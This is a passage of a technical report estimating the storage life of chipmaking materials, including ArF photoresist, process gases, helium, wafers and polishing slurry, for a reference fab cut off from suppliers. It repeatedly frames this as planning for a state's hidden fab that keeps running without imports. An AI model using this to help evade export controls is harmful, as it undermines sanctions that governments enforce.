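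Metal-oxide resists, a newer family for EUV, replace the polymer and acid chemistry with tiny clusters of tin oxide. Grenville (2013), who worked for Inpria, the company that developed them, reports in *Advances in Directly Patternable Metal Oxides for EUV Resist* that the first generation had a shelf-life problem. The second generation printed 18-nanometre lines for 15 weeks at room temperature without systematic deterioration. *Metal Oxide Photoresists* (Kocsis, De Schepper and colleagues, 2015) reports a stable dose over 200 days. The resist was also pumped repeatedly through a 5-nanometre filter, until it held fewer than three particles per millilitre, with no loss of printing performance. A fab could try filtering old stock this way, although a chemically amplified resist might not tolerate it as well.

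These tests support the claim that stated shelf life understates usable life for older resists kept cold. They make the claim plausible for ArF immersion resists, but a three-month test cannot show how a resist behaves after two years. The laboratory tests also give much more evidence about dose than about defects. In the patent application, the storage test measured only dose, and the separate defect test was too coarse to rule out harmful defects. A resist could get the best grade and still ruin every chip, because that grade allowed up to 0.05 defects per square centimetre. At that density, an AI chip of 6 square centimetres could collect 0.3 defects from a single layer, or nine from 30 layers.

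### Why fine lines tolerate less ageing

Small features contain few molecules, so random variation in the number of molecules takes up more of the margin for error. *Metal Oxide EUV Photoresists for N7 Relevant Patterns* (Meyers and Grenville, 2016) calculates this for a round hole 18 nanometres across in a chemically amplified resist 40 nanometres thick. At typical concentrations, that volume contains about 2,036 molecules of photoacid generator and 407 of quencher. The random variation in a count of *N* molecules is about √*N*, or about 45 for the generator and 20 for the quencher.

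A chip can have billions of such holes, and one bad hole can ruin it, so Meyers and Grenville allow for variations seven times that size. The amount of generator then varies by 7 × 45 / 2,036, or about 16%, from one hole to another, and the amount of quencher by about 35%. The same calculation gives 6% and 14% for a 45-nanometre hole, and 1.4% and 3% for a 200-nanometre hole. If ageing has removed a tenth of the quencher, the worst 18-nanometre holes will be much further from the intended mix than the worst 200-nanometre ones.

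This favours the reference fab somewhat. ArF immersion cannot print lines much narrower than about 40 nanometres in one exposure, so the fab makes its finest features by multiple patterning, and its photoresist never has to form an 18-nanometre hole directly. But multiple patterning carries errors in the printed pattern into the finished one. For example, when a fab builds narrow lines on the sides of a printed line, any error in the printed line's width changes the spacing between the finished pair.

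Exposure latitude measures how much the dose can vary before the width of a feature goes out of tolerance. Meyers and Grenville describe a process with a latitude of 22%, or about 11% either way, for a target width of 21 nanometres plus or minus 10%. That process used a metal-oxide EUV resist, so the figure is only a rough guide to other resists. An uncorrected drift of 6%, typical of IBM's resists after six months at 25 °C, would use up more than half of the margin on one side, and the fab needs that margin for other errors such as imperfect focus. A drift of 17%, which IBM measured in two of its resists at 30 °C, would put the width out of tolerance. The fab would have to recalibrate its exposure machines every few weeks, which is routine work but uses test wafers and machine time.

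Buying the whole stock from one batch would make testing easier. MacDowell and Puttlitz report that bottles of the same product from the same manufacturer can differ in sensitivity. Bottles from one batch, stored in one cold room, should change in sensitivity at about the same rate, so a test on one would serve for all of them. But if that batch were bad, the whole stockpile would be too.

Small losses per layer also multiply. If old photoresist ruined 1% of the chips at each of the reference fab's 80 mask layers, only 45% of the chips would escape this damage. An operator willing to accept half the usual yield could tolerate a loss of about 0.9% per layer, or about 2.3% if only 30 of the layers had features fine enough to be affected. Defects from old resist could exceed these limits before any problem with dose became obvious.

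### Cold storage and freezing

Refrigeration can extend shelf life by slowing the reactions in the bottle. ShinEtsuMicroSi's *CEM Temperature and Shelf life Requirements* (2004) provides a rare direct comparison for contrast-enhancement materials, which are coated on top of photoresist to sharpen the image. One product lasts four months at 18–24 °C and 12 months at 2–4 °C. Another goes from three months to 12, and others from six to 12 or from three to six. The company does not recommend refrigerating two of the products, which last 12 months at room temperature.

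These gains of two to four times are close to what a common rule of thumb predicts, that a reaction's speed halves for every 10 °C of cooling. For the two storage ranges, which are about 18 °C apart, the rule gives a factor of 3.5. At that rate, the drift of under 3% in the Shin-Etsu test after six months at 23 °C would take 21 months at 5 °C. For the better ArF resists in the patent application, three months at room temperature would correspond to about ten months in cold storage. This is a rough extrapolation, because each reaction responds differently to temperature and nobody tested these resists for that long. The effect appears to be stronger for some resists, since in IBM's data storage only 5 °C warmer roughly doubled or tripled the drift.

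That sensitivity also means that a cooling failure would damage the resists. At 30 °C, IBM's five resists shifted by 6 to 16% in 64 days. A hidden store would need reliable refrigeration and backup power, and temperature records would help the engineers decide which bottles were still usable.

Opening a refrigerated bottle while it is still cold lets moisture from the air condense in the resist and damage it, so MicroChemicals advises taking the bottle out the evening before use. Repeatedly cooling and warming a large container adds to the risk, so it is better to divide the resist into small bottles at the start. After filling, the resist needs a few hours to release trapped air bubbles.

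Freezing temperatures might slow ageing further. By the rule of thumb, reactions at –20 °C would be almost six times slower than at 5 °C. The usual solvents stay liquid far below –20 °C, but they dissolve less when cold, so an ingredient such as the photoacid generator or the polymer could come out of solution as fine particles. Warming might not dissolve all of them again. MicroChemicals describes this problem in another fab chemical, buffered hydrofluoric acid, where small crystals remain for days after thawing and can settle on wafers. It would be sensible to store a few bottles of each resist at –20 °C first, warm them after some weeks, and count particles and defects on test wafers. A state preparing a stockpile in advance has time for this test, but a fab already cut off would risk ruining its stock.

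### Undercoats, developer and thinner

The antireflective coatings under the photoresist resemble it in composition and probably in storage life. Many contain ingredients that link together into a hard film when the wafer is baked (205 °C for 60 seconds in the patent application's ArF test). A little linking can also happen in the bottle and form gel particles. Refrigeration should slow this considerably, because the reaction normally needs high heat. Published shelf lives for these coatings are as scarce as those for ArF resist, so the estimates below treat them like ArF resist.

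Developer, an alkaline solution in water, is simpler to store. It weakens mainly by absorbing carbon dioxide, either from air that enters when someone opens the container or slowly through the container walls. The air in the container matters little, because by MicroChemicals' figures a litre of developer contains roughly 15,000 times as much alkali as a litre of air contains carbon dioxide. The concentrate that the reference fab would store is about ten times stronger than this developer. The fab would mainly need to keep it from freezing. Kayaku gives developers a shelf life of 13 or 24 months, depending on the product. A fab could measure the strength of old developer in minutes and add concentrate to correct it.

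Thinners and the solvents that clean resist off wafer edges are mostly single liquids or simple mixtures. Kayaku guarantees its own for 12 to 24 months. Since these liquids contain no light-sensitive ingredients, a state with a competent chemical plant could redistil old stock or make new solvent.

The reference fab starts with its photomasks already made, but replacing a damaged one requires a blank plate, often coated with a chemically amplified resist that also ages. Qian, Chan and colleagues (2002), in *Photomask blank shelf-life study on e-beam chemically amplified resists*, expected the age of coated blanks to strongly affect line width in advanced masks. Duplicate masks made before the cut-off would avoid the problem.

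### Storing the ingredients separately

Many of the ageing reactions occur only when two ingredients are in the same solution. The quencher that failed in the Shin-Etsu test was stable until it was mixed with the fluorinated polymer. A state could store the polymer as a dry powder, the photoacid generator and quencher as separate solids, and the solvent in drums, then mix fresh resist every few months.

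Storing a resist's ingredients unmixed can greatly extend its life. An extreme example is a laboratory resist for writing patterns with a laser, which has little in common with a fab's resists. *Initiator-free photo-crosslinkable cellulose-based resists for fabricating submicron patterns via direct laser writing* (2022) reports that the mixed resist lasts about one day, while the materials for mixing it keep for a couple of months at –18 °C. Chemically amplified resists are much more stable once mixed, so the proportional gain would be smaller, but separate storage could still add years if the dry ingredients keep well.

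Mixing the resist is the difficult part. The patent application recommends a clean room, a sealed tank under inert gas and a filter in the circulation pipe. If the gas pressure is too high, too much gas dissolves in the resist and causes defects in the pattern. The operator also needs the recipe, but JSR Micro's safety sheet lists the polymer and the photoacid generator only as proprietary. Each new batch would have to match the last one closely enough for the fab to keep its existing exposure settings.

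A state able to do this would already have most of what it needs to make its own resist. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* reports that each new chip generation takes hundreds of test cycles between the resist supplier and the chipmaker. Chinese firms have made progress with i-line and KrF resists, but they supply less than 5% of China's ArF and EUV resist. The reference fab needs only about 2,500 bottles of resist a year, so even a very small producer could supply enough. It would be harder to make ArF resist good enough for the finest layers and get it through requalification, which usually takes a chipmaker a year or more. If a domestic supplier did both, ArF resist would no longer limit how long the fab could run.

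### Estimated usable life

For a state without such a supplier, the table gives this report's own estimates of usable life for stock kept at about 5 °C, counted from the date of manufacture. The low figure for photoresist assumes that it lasts no longer than its stated shelf life, taken as 12 months. The central figure for ArF immersion resist is 24 months. Shin-Etsu's resists would have drifted by 3% at 21 months, but the fab can correct the dose to allow slightly longer use. The high figure, 36 months, assumes that ArF resist ages as slowly as the i-line resist in Ottawa. The i-line figures are higher because i-line layers are coarse and tolerate more drift.

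| Material | Stated shelf life | Longest storage reported | Usable life, low / central / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line photoresist | 9–12 months | About two years past expiry, refrigerated | 12 / 36 / 48 months |
| KrF photoresist | Rarely published | At least one year past expiry, refrigerated | 12 / 24 / 36 months |
| ArF immersion photoresist | Rarely published | 3 months at room temperature | 12 / 24 / 36 months |
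| EUV photoresist, chemically amplified | Rarely published | 6 months at 23 °C | Not used by the reference fab |
| EUV photoresist, metal-oxide | Rarely published | 200 days at room temperature | Not used by the reference fab |
| Antireflective undercoats | Rarely published | None | 12 / 24 / 36 months |
| Developer | 13–24 months | None | 24 / 48 / 60 months |
| Thinners and edge solvents | 12–24 months | None | 24 / 48 / 60 months |

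The ArF figures are the least certain in the table and matter most, because the fab cannot print its finest layers without ArF resist. Suppliers could resolve much of the uncertainty by testing samples retained from old batches on real patterns, which they can do years later. Each figure counts from manufacture, so the fab's endurance is that figure minus the resist's age at the last delivery. If the final shipment of ArF resist were two months old when it arrived, the central estimate would leave the fab 22 months.

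## Process gases, helium and gases made on site

Most of the gases a fab uses would outlast its photoresist. Neon, argon and nitrogen trifluoride hardly change in a sealed cylinder, so they last until the fab uses them up. Some reactive gases spoil. Diborane breaks down by itself, and hydrogen bromide picks up impurities from its cylinder. Liquid helium starts to escape after about six weeks. A fab barely needs to stockpile nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen, because it uses so much of them that suppliers usually make them on site or next door.

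### Stable gases in cylinders

Neon, argon, krypton and xenon do not react with steel or moisture, so a sound cylinder should hold them unchanged for decades. Carbon tetrafluoride and nitrogen trifluoride, which fabs use for etching and for cleaning deposition chambers, are nearly as inert at room temperature. These gases can still become less pure if the cylinder was badly dried, because water clinging to the inside slowly comes off into the gas. Henderson and Pearlstein (1997), in *Cylinder Package effects on the purity of the electronic specialty gases*, explain that this contamination gets worse as the cylinder empties, because the water mixes with less gas.

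Henderson and Pearlstein, who worked for the American supplier Air Products, report that gases in well-prepared cylinders, even reactive ones such as silane, hydrogen chloride and hydrogen bromide, had the same composition more than two years after filling. *What Is the Shelf Life of Electronic Specialty Gases?* (2005) reviews several such studies and puts the shelf life at two to three years or more in almost all cases. These figures are minimums, because the gas was still good when last tested.

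Suppliers guarantee similar periods. The French supplier Air Liquide's brochure *Ultra High Purity Delivery of Electronics Specialty Gases in Europe* (2015) lists 36 months for silane and carbon tetrafluoride, 24 to 36 for nitrogen trifluoride, and 24 for ammonia, chlorine and hydrogen bromide. It lists only 12 months for hydrogen, which does not decay in a cylinder, so a short stated shelf life does not prove that a gas goes bad. Air Products' *Calibration Gas Datasheet* gives 60 months for mixtures of non-reactive gases.

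A fab needs neon because the lasers in DUV lithography machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, a summary from the US Geological Survey, puts American neon consumption at 230 million litres in 2025, with 32% going to semiconductors. That share is about 74 million litres, or 7,400 cylinders of 50 litres at 200 bar. The reference fab would need a tiny part of that, probably no more than a few hundred cylinders a year. It could also clean and reuse the gas. SK hynix has developed a recycling process since the 2022 neon shortage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Develops Neon Gas Recycling Technology*. Hwang (2024), in *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing*, reports that Samsung has used recycled neon in mass production without harming chip quality.

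The cylinders holding these gases may fail before the gases degrade. The US Department of Energy (2019) warns that cylinders stored outdoors often begin to degrade after two to three years, and that rust can make the caps over their valves stick. Regulators also require pressure tests, which Air Liquide says are due in Europe every three years for most corrosive gases, every five for toxic gases and every ten for the rest. The tester has to empty the cylinder, so the gas must be transferred or lost. A hidden fab could ignore the deadline for cylinders that never leave the site, but the chance of a leak would grow each year.

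General storage rules add floor space and equipment to a stockpile. The operator has to keep flammable gases away from ignition sources and oxidising gases. Toxic gases need good ventilation and, in practice, leak alarms. A roof and shade protect every kind of cylinder. These precautions are normal for a chemical plant, but 6,000 cylinders of several incompatible gases need more than one shed.

### Gases that decompose or pick up impurities

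Diborane, which fabs use to add boron to silicon, is the clearest case of a gas that spoils. Even in a clean, sealed cylinder it slowly turns into hydrogen and heavier boron compounds, some of them solid. The solids clog the valves that control the gas and can reach the wafers.

Concentrated diborane decomposes faster, so suppliers dilute it to 5% or less in hydrogen or nitrogen. Air Products' *Diborane (B2H6) Storage and Delivery* (2013) gives such mixtures a shelf life of 180 days. Henderson and Pearlstein calculate that a 5% mixture loses 18% of its diborane in a year at 20 °C but only 2.9% at 4 °C. This fits Air Products' rule that the rate doubles with every 6 °C of warming, which implies that cooling by 16 °C would slow decomposition about sixfold. An email posted by MIT (2013) mentions a production site that kept its diborane at 4 °C.

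At 2.9% a year, the mixture would take about three and a half years to lose a tenth of its diborane. An engineer could make up for that loss by increasing the gas flow. Air Products already advises customers with critical processes to test each new cylinder and adjust the flow. Regularly replaced filters catch some of the solids. Air Products calls refrigerated storage costly and awkward, but it was writing for customers who can reorder. A fab that already keeps a cold room for photoresist could build a second one for its diborane. It could also replace some of the diborane with another source of boron, boron trifluoride, which has a stated shelf life of 24 months.

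Hydrogen bromide and hydrogen chloride, which fabs use for etching, do not break down like this, but they can corrode the cylinder valve. When moist air gets into a valve, the gas attacks the steel, and the rust soaks up water and releases it later. Henderson and Pearlstein describe a test with two cylinders of hydrogen chloride from the same source, one with a clean valve and one with a corroded valve. Gas from the clean valve contained less than 1 part per million of water after ten minutes, while gas from the corroded valve still contained more than 3 parts per million after four hours. The valve on an unopened cylinder should stay dry, so corrosion is probably less of a problem for a stockpile than for cylinders in use.

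Many of these gases are liquid under pressure, and most of their impurities stay in the liquid as the gas comes off. The last gas drawn from a cylinder is therefore the least pure, and Henderson and Pearlstein recommend replacing a cylinder while some liquid remains. Because some liquid is left unused, the stockpile has to be somewhat larger than the amount the fab expects to use.

Dilute mixtures of reactive gases age faster than the pure gases. Air Liquide's *Guaranteeing shelf life for calibration gases used in emissions measurement equipment* attributes this to reactions with the cylinder wall and with traces of moisture and oxygen. If the wall reacts with a fixed amount of gas, the fraction of the reactive gas lost is a hundred times larger in a 1% mixture than in the pure gas. Air Products lists a shelf life of 12 months for dilute chlorine and hydrogen chloride, while Air Liquide lists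 24 months for the undiluted gases.

This affects lithography because the lasers need a little fluorine in their neon, and fluorine reacts with almost everything. Laser operators can add more of the mixture as the fluorine in the chamber runs low, so a cylinder that has lost some fluorine stays useful for a time. They can also avoid storing the mixture. Laser Focus World's *Pay attention to detail to realize laser gas benefits* describes a generator that makes the reactive gas beside the laser, from reactants that last several months to several years. The longest figure is for a laser that uses chlorine, and engineers would have to adapt such a generator to a modern lithography machine. Operators could also blend the mixture on site from more concentrated fluorine.

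### Precursors for deposition

The gases that leave solid films on a wafer are called precursors. Silane, which deposits silicon and its compounds, has a stated shelf life of 36 months, among the longest. Air Liquide gives 24 months for dichlorosilane and for tungsten hexafluoride, which deposits tungsten in the contacts between transistors and wiring. The shelf life is 12 months for disilane, for germane, which supplies the germanium in some transistors, and for hexafluorobutadiene, a gas used to etch narrow holes.

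The 12-month figures could reflect slow decomposition, or the same commercial caution that gives hydrogen 12 months. The finding that almost all electronic gases last two to three years or more suggests that most of the gases with 12-month figures would last longer than stated, but Henderson and Pearlstein describe published tests of silane, hydrogen bromide and hydrogen chloride, not of germane or hexafluorobutadiene. The cylinder material matters too. Nickel speeds up the breakdown of silane, phosphine, arsine and diborane, so a nickel-lined cylinder that suits a corrosive gas could shorten the life of these four gases.

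Some films need metals such as hafnium or titanium, which arrive in liquid or solid compounds that the machine heats into a vapour. Air Liquide's list does not cover these compounds. Simple chlorides of both metals should keep for years if they stay dry. Compounds that attach carbon-containing groups to the metal keep less well, because many react with traces of water and some decompose slowly when warm. A state with time to prepare could choose the chlorides where its process allows and keep the rest cold. Fabs use these compounds in small quantities, so they would be easy to store, but it would be harder to notice that one had degraded before it ruined some wafers.

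### Helium as a liquid and as a gas

Helium never decomposes, but it is awkward to store. According to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026), fabs use it to carry heat away from the back of the wafer during lithography and etching, carry other gases into deposition chambers, and detect leaks. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*, finds no good substitute.

Suppliers ship helium over long distances as a liquid at –269 °C. Linde Engineering's *Icy Travels* describes a typical container, which is 12 metres long and holds about 40,000 litres of liquid, or 28,000 cubic metres as gas. A vacuum and a jacket of liquid nitrogen keep most of the heat out, but the rest warms the helium and raises the pressure until the container has to release gas. Linde Engineering's *UN portable tank for helium* gives at least 40 days, and sometimes more than 60, before the pressure reaches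 its limit of 5.7 bar. A newer model lasts more than 48 days at an ambient temperature of 30 °C, according to Linde Engineering's *Helium Solutions*.

The container starts to lose helium on day 41 but is not yet empty. That time limit is close to the industry's own storage limit, which a consultant quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* estimates at about six weeks' supply.

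How badly this suits the reference fab depends on how much helium it uses, and few public figures exist. Samsung's *Using Recycled Materials* reports that recovering helium on one production line saves about 4.7 tonnes a year. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) cites a projection that the same system on every line would cut Samsung's total helium use by 18.6%. If the first line also saved 18.6%, it used about 25 tonnes a year, or 150,000 cubic metres. If it started 100,000 wafers a month, which is a guess, each wafer took about 0.12 cubic metres. A small fab probably wastes more, so the calculations here assume 0.5 cubic metres per wafer, or 30,000 cubic metres a year for the reference fab. The true figure could easily be a few times lower or higher.

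On that assumption, one container holds about 11 months' supply, but it starts to vent after six or seven weeks, so the fab would lose much of the helium before it could use it. A large fab empties its containers faster and loses less.

The solution is to let the helium warm up and store it as compressed gas. Linde's branches routinely fill gas cylinders from liquid containers. A 50-litre cylinder at 200 bar holds roughly 10 cubic metres, so one container fills about 2,800 cylinders. The reference fab would need 3,000 cylinders for a one-year supply and 6,000 for two years. That doubles the number of cylinders in the gas stockpile and adds about 1,200 square metres of storage. Helium can seep through rubber and plastic seals but hardly passes through steel, so cylinders with good metal valves should keep it for many years.

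Gas companies also store helium underground, on a much larger scale. Air Liquide's *World premiere* describes a salt cavern 1,300 metres underground in Germany that can hold more than a year of the company's helium supply. A cavern that Linde opened in Texas holds more than three billion cubic feet, or about 83 million cubic metres, according to Chemical Processing's *Linde Commissions Helium Storage Cavern* (2025). A single hidden fab would not need that much storage, but a state that already had such a cavern for its hospitals and other industries could quietly supply the fab from it.

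### How recovery stretches the stock

A fab can also capture, purify and reuse its helium. If it uses *U* cubic metres a month and recovers a share *r*, it draws only (1 – *r*) × *U* from the stock each month. A stock of *S* cubic metres then lasts *S* / ((1 – *r*) × *U*) months, which is 1/(1 – *r*) times as long as without recovery. At 80% recovery, the stock lasts five times as long.

| Share of all helium recovered | Factor 1/(1 – *r*) | A 24-month stock lasts |
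|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 24 months |
| 18.6% | 1.23 | 29 months |
| 50% | 2 | 48 months |
| 80% | 5 | 10 years |
| 90% | 10 | 20 years |

The life of a stock rises steeply at high recovery rates. If a leaking pipe lowers recovery from 90% to 80%, the stock lasts half as long.

Hutcheson credits TSMC with recovering 80 to 90% of the helium it uses. Recovery at that rate would make helium a minor concern, but other sources give reason to doubt that the figure applies to a whole fab. TrendForce, citing Forbes, gives the same range only for "leading fabs". Samsung calls its system the first in the industry to capture high-purity exhaust helium, and had it on one production line as of 2025. Silicon Semiconductor's *IDTechEx looks at sustainable helium use* treats recycling as a practice chipmakers have yet to adopt from other industries. Goodin finds that large-volume users in the United States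 seldom recycled helium, although closed-loop systems were becoming more common.

The high and low figures may measure different things. A purifier might return 90% of the helium that reaches it, while most of the fab's helium leaks into etching chambers and leaves with the waste gases. If only a fifth reaches the purifier, recovery across the fab is 18%, close to the projection for Samsung. The formula uses the share recovered from all the helium the fab uses. For a new and secret fab, 20% seems the safer planning figure, with 80% as the best case. If a state planned on recovering 80% but recovered only 20%, its stock would last a quarter as long as planned.

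### Nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen

Fabs use nitrogen to keep air and moisture away from wafers and to flush pipes and pumps. Air Liquide's *Electronics Carrier Gas Yard* (2026) lists plants that make between 4,000 and 65,000 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. The plants compress air, remove the water and carbon dioxide, and cool the rest until it can be distilled. Nitrogen, argon and oxygen boil at slightly different temperatures, so a plant designed to separate them can deliver all three.

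Nobody stockpiles nitrogen, because the volumes are too large and the liquid boils off in storage. Even the smallest of these plants makes 35 million cubic metres in a year of continuous running, which as a liquid would fill about 270 tanks of 200 cubic metres. That is well over twice as many tanks as the reference fab would need for two years of acids and solvents. Larger sites use far more. Air Liquide's *Long-term contracts, local production* mentions agreements in Beijing and Shenzhen for up to 90,000 cubic metres an hour.

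Fabs keep some liquid nitrogen for breakdowns. If the reference fab used the whole output of the smallest plant, a 200-cubic-metre tank would last about 32 hours. Air Liquide puts the average availability of its plants at over 99%, which allows up to 88 hours of downtime a year. Three tanks would cover that even if it came all at once, but a failure that took weeks to repair would stop the fab.

Hydrogen usually comes from a plant nearby too. RBN Energy reports that suppliers typically build dedicated plants and connect them to advanced fabs by pipeline instead of trucking the gases in. Air Liquide's *Dresden* describes three air separation units and two hydrogen units for one chip site in Germany. In Arizona, Air Liquide (2026) is building a plant that will make hydrogen and capture the carbon, which suggests that the feedstock is natural gas. A state without natural gas could make hydrogen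 by splitting water with electricity. The reference fab also needs less hydrogen than the newest plants because it has no EUV machines, which consume a lot of it.

### Gases a state could make itself

Nitrogen, oxygen and argon come from air, and any industrial country can build a plant to separate them. Neon, krypton and xenon also come from air, but it contains only traces of them. The air that feeds a nitrogen plant of 4,000 cubic metres an hour contains roughly 800 cubic metres of neon a year, or about 80 cylinders. Collecting it takes extra equipment, and Goodin notes that only a small number of American plants produce these gases, so stocking them in advance is easier.

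Ammonia, chlorine and hydrogen chloride are ordinary industrial chemicals, but purifying them is hard, and the fab would have to requalify each one. Silane and the fluorinated gases need specialised plants, but makers of solar panels and flat screens also buy them. A country with those industries may already produce these gases at home, in quantities large enough to hide one small fab's consumption.

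Producers extract helium from natural gas, and only where the gas contains enough of it. Goodin lists eight producing countries, including China, which produced 3 million cubic metres in 2025. The reference fab would need about 1% of that. Chipmaking also requires very pure helium, and TrendForce cites an estimate that China can produce 1.2 million cubic metres of this grade a year, about 5% of China's demand. The fab would need 2.5% of that high-purity capacity. China or Russia could therefore supply a hidden fab without importing helium, while Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would have to rely on a stockpile.

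### The first gas to run short

The table gives this report's estimates of usable life, counted from filling. The low figures mostly follow the stated shelf life. The low figure for diborane is one year because Air Products expects dilute mixtures to stay fairly stable for up to a year, even at room temperature. The central figures assume dry indoor storage, with refrigeration for diborane and the delicate metal compounds. The central figures for laser mixtures and metal compounds are guesses based on their chemistry.

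| Gas | What ends the supply | Stated shelf life | Usable life, low / central / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon, argon, krypton, xenon | Amount bought | 60 months for non-reactive mixtures | 60 / 120 / 120 months |
| Silane, carbon tetrafluoride, nitrogen trifluoride | Amount bought, state of the cylinders | 24–36 months | 24 / 60 / 120 months |
| Hydrogen bromide, hydrogen chloride, chlorine, tungsten hexafluoride | Corrosion and moisture | 24 months | 24 / 48 / 60 months |
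| Germane, disilane, hexafluorobutadiene | Uncertain | 12 months | 12 / 36 / 48 months |
| Delicate metal compounds for deposition | Moisture, slow decomposition | Varies | 12 / 36 / 48 months |
| Dilute diborane at 4 °C | Decomposition | 6 months | 12 / 42 / 60 months |
| Fluorine mixtures for lasers | Reaction with the cylinder | 6–24 months for similar mixtures | 12 / 24 / 36 months |
| Helium, liquid | Boil-off | 40–60 days | 1 / 2 / 3 months |
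| Helium, compressed | Amount bought | None needed | 60 / 120 / 120 months |
| Nitrogen, oxygen, hydrogen | Breakdown of the plant | Made as needed | No limit while the plant runs |

If a fab's owner had only filled the usual liquid containers, helium would be the first gas to run out. The fab could run for about two months, far less time than its photoresist would allow. Compressors and a few thousand cylinders would solve this problem, and a state that had planned the rest of its stockpile would be unlikely to overlook them.

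With the helium compressed, the fluorine mixture for the lasers would be the next gas to fail, at about 24 months. That is almost the same as the central estimate for ArF photoresist, so it would shorten the fab's running time little or not at all. If the operators made or blended the mixture themselves, the shortest central estimate among the gases would rise to 36 months, a year longer than the estimate for the photoresist.

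## Silicon wafers, polishing slurries and wet chemicals

Slurry, acids and solvents make up about 99% of the weight of the reference fab's two-year stockpile. They would shorten the fab's running time only if they spoiled before the ArF photoresist, which should stay usable for about 24 months. Wafers and most wet chemicals probably would not shorten it, because a fab can clean old wafers and purify old acids. Polishing slurry is the most likely to fail early, because its particles form clumps that scratch wafers, and refrigeration doesn't seem to slow the clumping.

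### What happens to a wafer in its box

The surface of a bare silicon wafer reacts with oxygen and moisture to form a film of silicon dioxide, called native oxide. The film grows more slowly as it thickens, because oxygen has to pass through it to reach fresh silicon. *H2O2 cleaning stabilizes reference wafers* (Semiconductor Digest, 1998) describes a one-year study by Rudolph Technologies, an American maker of measuring equipment. The engineers etched a wafer back to bare silicon and immediately measured a film 1.2 nanometres thick. The film was about 1.7 nanometres thick after six months, then grew by about 0.02 nanometres a month. At that rate, it would be about 2.1 nanometres thick after two years and 2.3 after three.

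Fabs routinely remove films that thin by dipping wafers in dilute hydrofluoric acid before steps that need bare silicon. The acid dissolves two nanometres of oxide in about a minute. Rudolph Technologies instead cleaned its wafer with hydrogen peroxide, which gave a repeatable surface. Peroxide removes organic dirt but doesn't dissolve oxide, so part of the growth was probably dirt from the air. Applied Physics, a supplier of calibration wafers, notes that one or two years of oxide growth affects the signal of the laser scanners that inspect wafers for particles.

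Haze is a faint clouding of the polished surface caused by many tiny particles scattering light. The patent *Control of time-dependent haze in the manufacture of integrated circuits* repeats one proposed explanation, that hydrogen or hydroxide ions soak into the silicon during the wafer's last wash, slowly come out during storage, and react with oxygen or moisture to form grains of silicon dioxide. *Control of Time-Dependent Contamination during Bonding of Semiconductor and Optical Substrates* (2008) instead attributes haze to organic vapours that meet moisture on the surface. Filling the storage box with dry nitrogen should help in either case, since both mechanisms need oxygen or moisture from the air.

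Some organic vapours come from the box itself, whose plastics and gaskets give off traces of softeners, antioxidants and silicones that settle on the wafers. *VOC induced particle generation during wafer transportation and its solution* (2010) describes particles that formed on 300 mm wafers in a standard shipping box. In slides from the chipmaker Intel, Sun and Ayre (2003) list effects of organic contamination, including insulating layers that break down at a lower voltage and films that peel off. In one case, a flame retardant evaporated from air filters and left phosphorus on test wafers, roughly in proportion to exposure time. Phosphorus changes the electrical behaviour of silicon, so it can spoil transistors without leaving a visible mark.

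Suppliers put no expiry date on wafers. Wafer World's *Do Wafers Lose Effectiveness Over Time* advises customers to use them within 18 months and warns of significant surface degradation after that. The company's *Factors That Could Make Stored Wafers Ineffective* (2022) gives the same period for wafers kept under controlled conditions. UniversityWafer's *Best Practices For Handling Silicon Wafers* recommends 18–25 °C, 30–60% humidity and containers that don't contaminate the wafers. Public storage terms from the large makers of 300 mm wafers are hard to find. The 18-month figure looks cautious given how slowly the film grew in the Rudolph study, and a wafer seller has some reason to prefer a short storage period.

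How well recleaning restores a wafer depends on what is on it. Ruzyllo, in *Control of organic contamination of silicon surfaces*, tested briefly heating wafers with a halogen lamp in air to drive off organic contamination. This worked as well as wet cleaning after shipment or short storage, but less well in other cases. The standard wet cleans are stronger, and the reference fab already owns the machines for them. Hydrofluoric acid would also dissolve silicon dioxide haze. Wafers that stay dirty or rough after cleaning can be repolished as a last resort, as companies already do with used test wafers. Suppliers such as Vibrantz sell slurries for this.

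Many logic processes start from epitaxial wafers, which have an extra layer of very pure silicon, usually a few micrometres thick, grown on the polished surface. This layer should oxidise and collect dirt much as a polished wafer does. Recleaning is safe because an oxide film of 2.3 nanometres uses up only about one nanometre of silicon, but repolishing could remove most of the layer. A state could store polished wafers and grow the layer shortly before use, but would then need another type of machine and spare parts for it.

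### How slurry particles clump

The abrasive particles in a slurry are usually silica or ceria (cerium oxide). They carry charges of the same sign, so they repel one another, and many suppliers add a polymer that coats them and keeps them further apart. But if two particles collide hard enough to touch, short-range attraction holds them together. Entegris (2016), an American supplier of filters and slurries, notes that such suspensions are thermodynamically unstable. Every slurry will therefore clump eventually, although additives can delay it.

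Dissolved salts and acids can weaken the repulsion between slurry particles. Entegris' *The Effects of Chemistry and Environment on CMP Slurries* describes a laboratory test of one alumina slurry diluted to the same acidity with two different acids. The slurry diluted with sulphuric acid contained particles as large as 70 micrometres, while the one diluted with nitric acid had none above 10. A fab could therefore ruin a well-preserved slurry in minutes by mixing in the wrong amount of a chemical.

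Clumps scratch the wafer because the pad presses the slurry particles against it. Particles of normal size share the load, but a much larger clump takes more of it and can gouge the surface. Remsen, Anjur and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of large particle count in fumed silica slurries and its correlation*, polished silicon dioxide films with fumed silica, which is silica made in a flame. The number of scratches rose in proportion to the number of large particles, and the particles that caused scratches were bigger than about 0.68 micrometres.

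Very few clumps are enough to do this. In that study, two slurries had to differ by at least 180,000 large particles per gram before their predicted scratch counts differed reliably. If each particle were a silica sphere just over the threshold size, 180,000 of them would weigh about 65 billionths of a gram, too little to show up in a measurement of average particle size. Entegris says oversized solids can hurt yield at a level of 0.005%, though it sells the instrument that counts them. *Shear thickening and defect formation of fumed silica CMP slurries* (2013) reports an extreme case, in which a slurry that had thickened under vigorous stirring made up to seven times as many scratches as the normal slurry. The thickened slurry contained many particles of 0.3 micrometres or more, which the researchers could not detect in the normal one.

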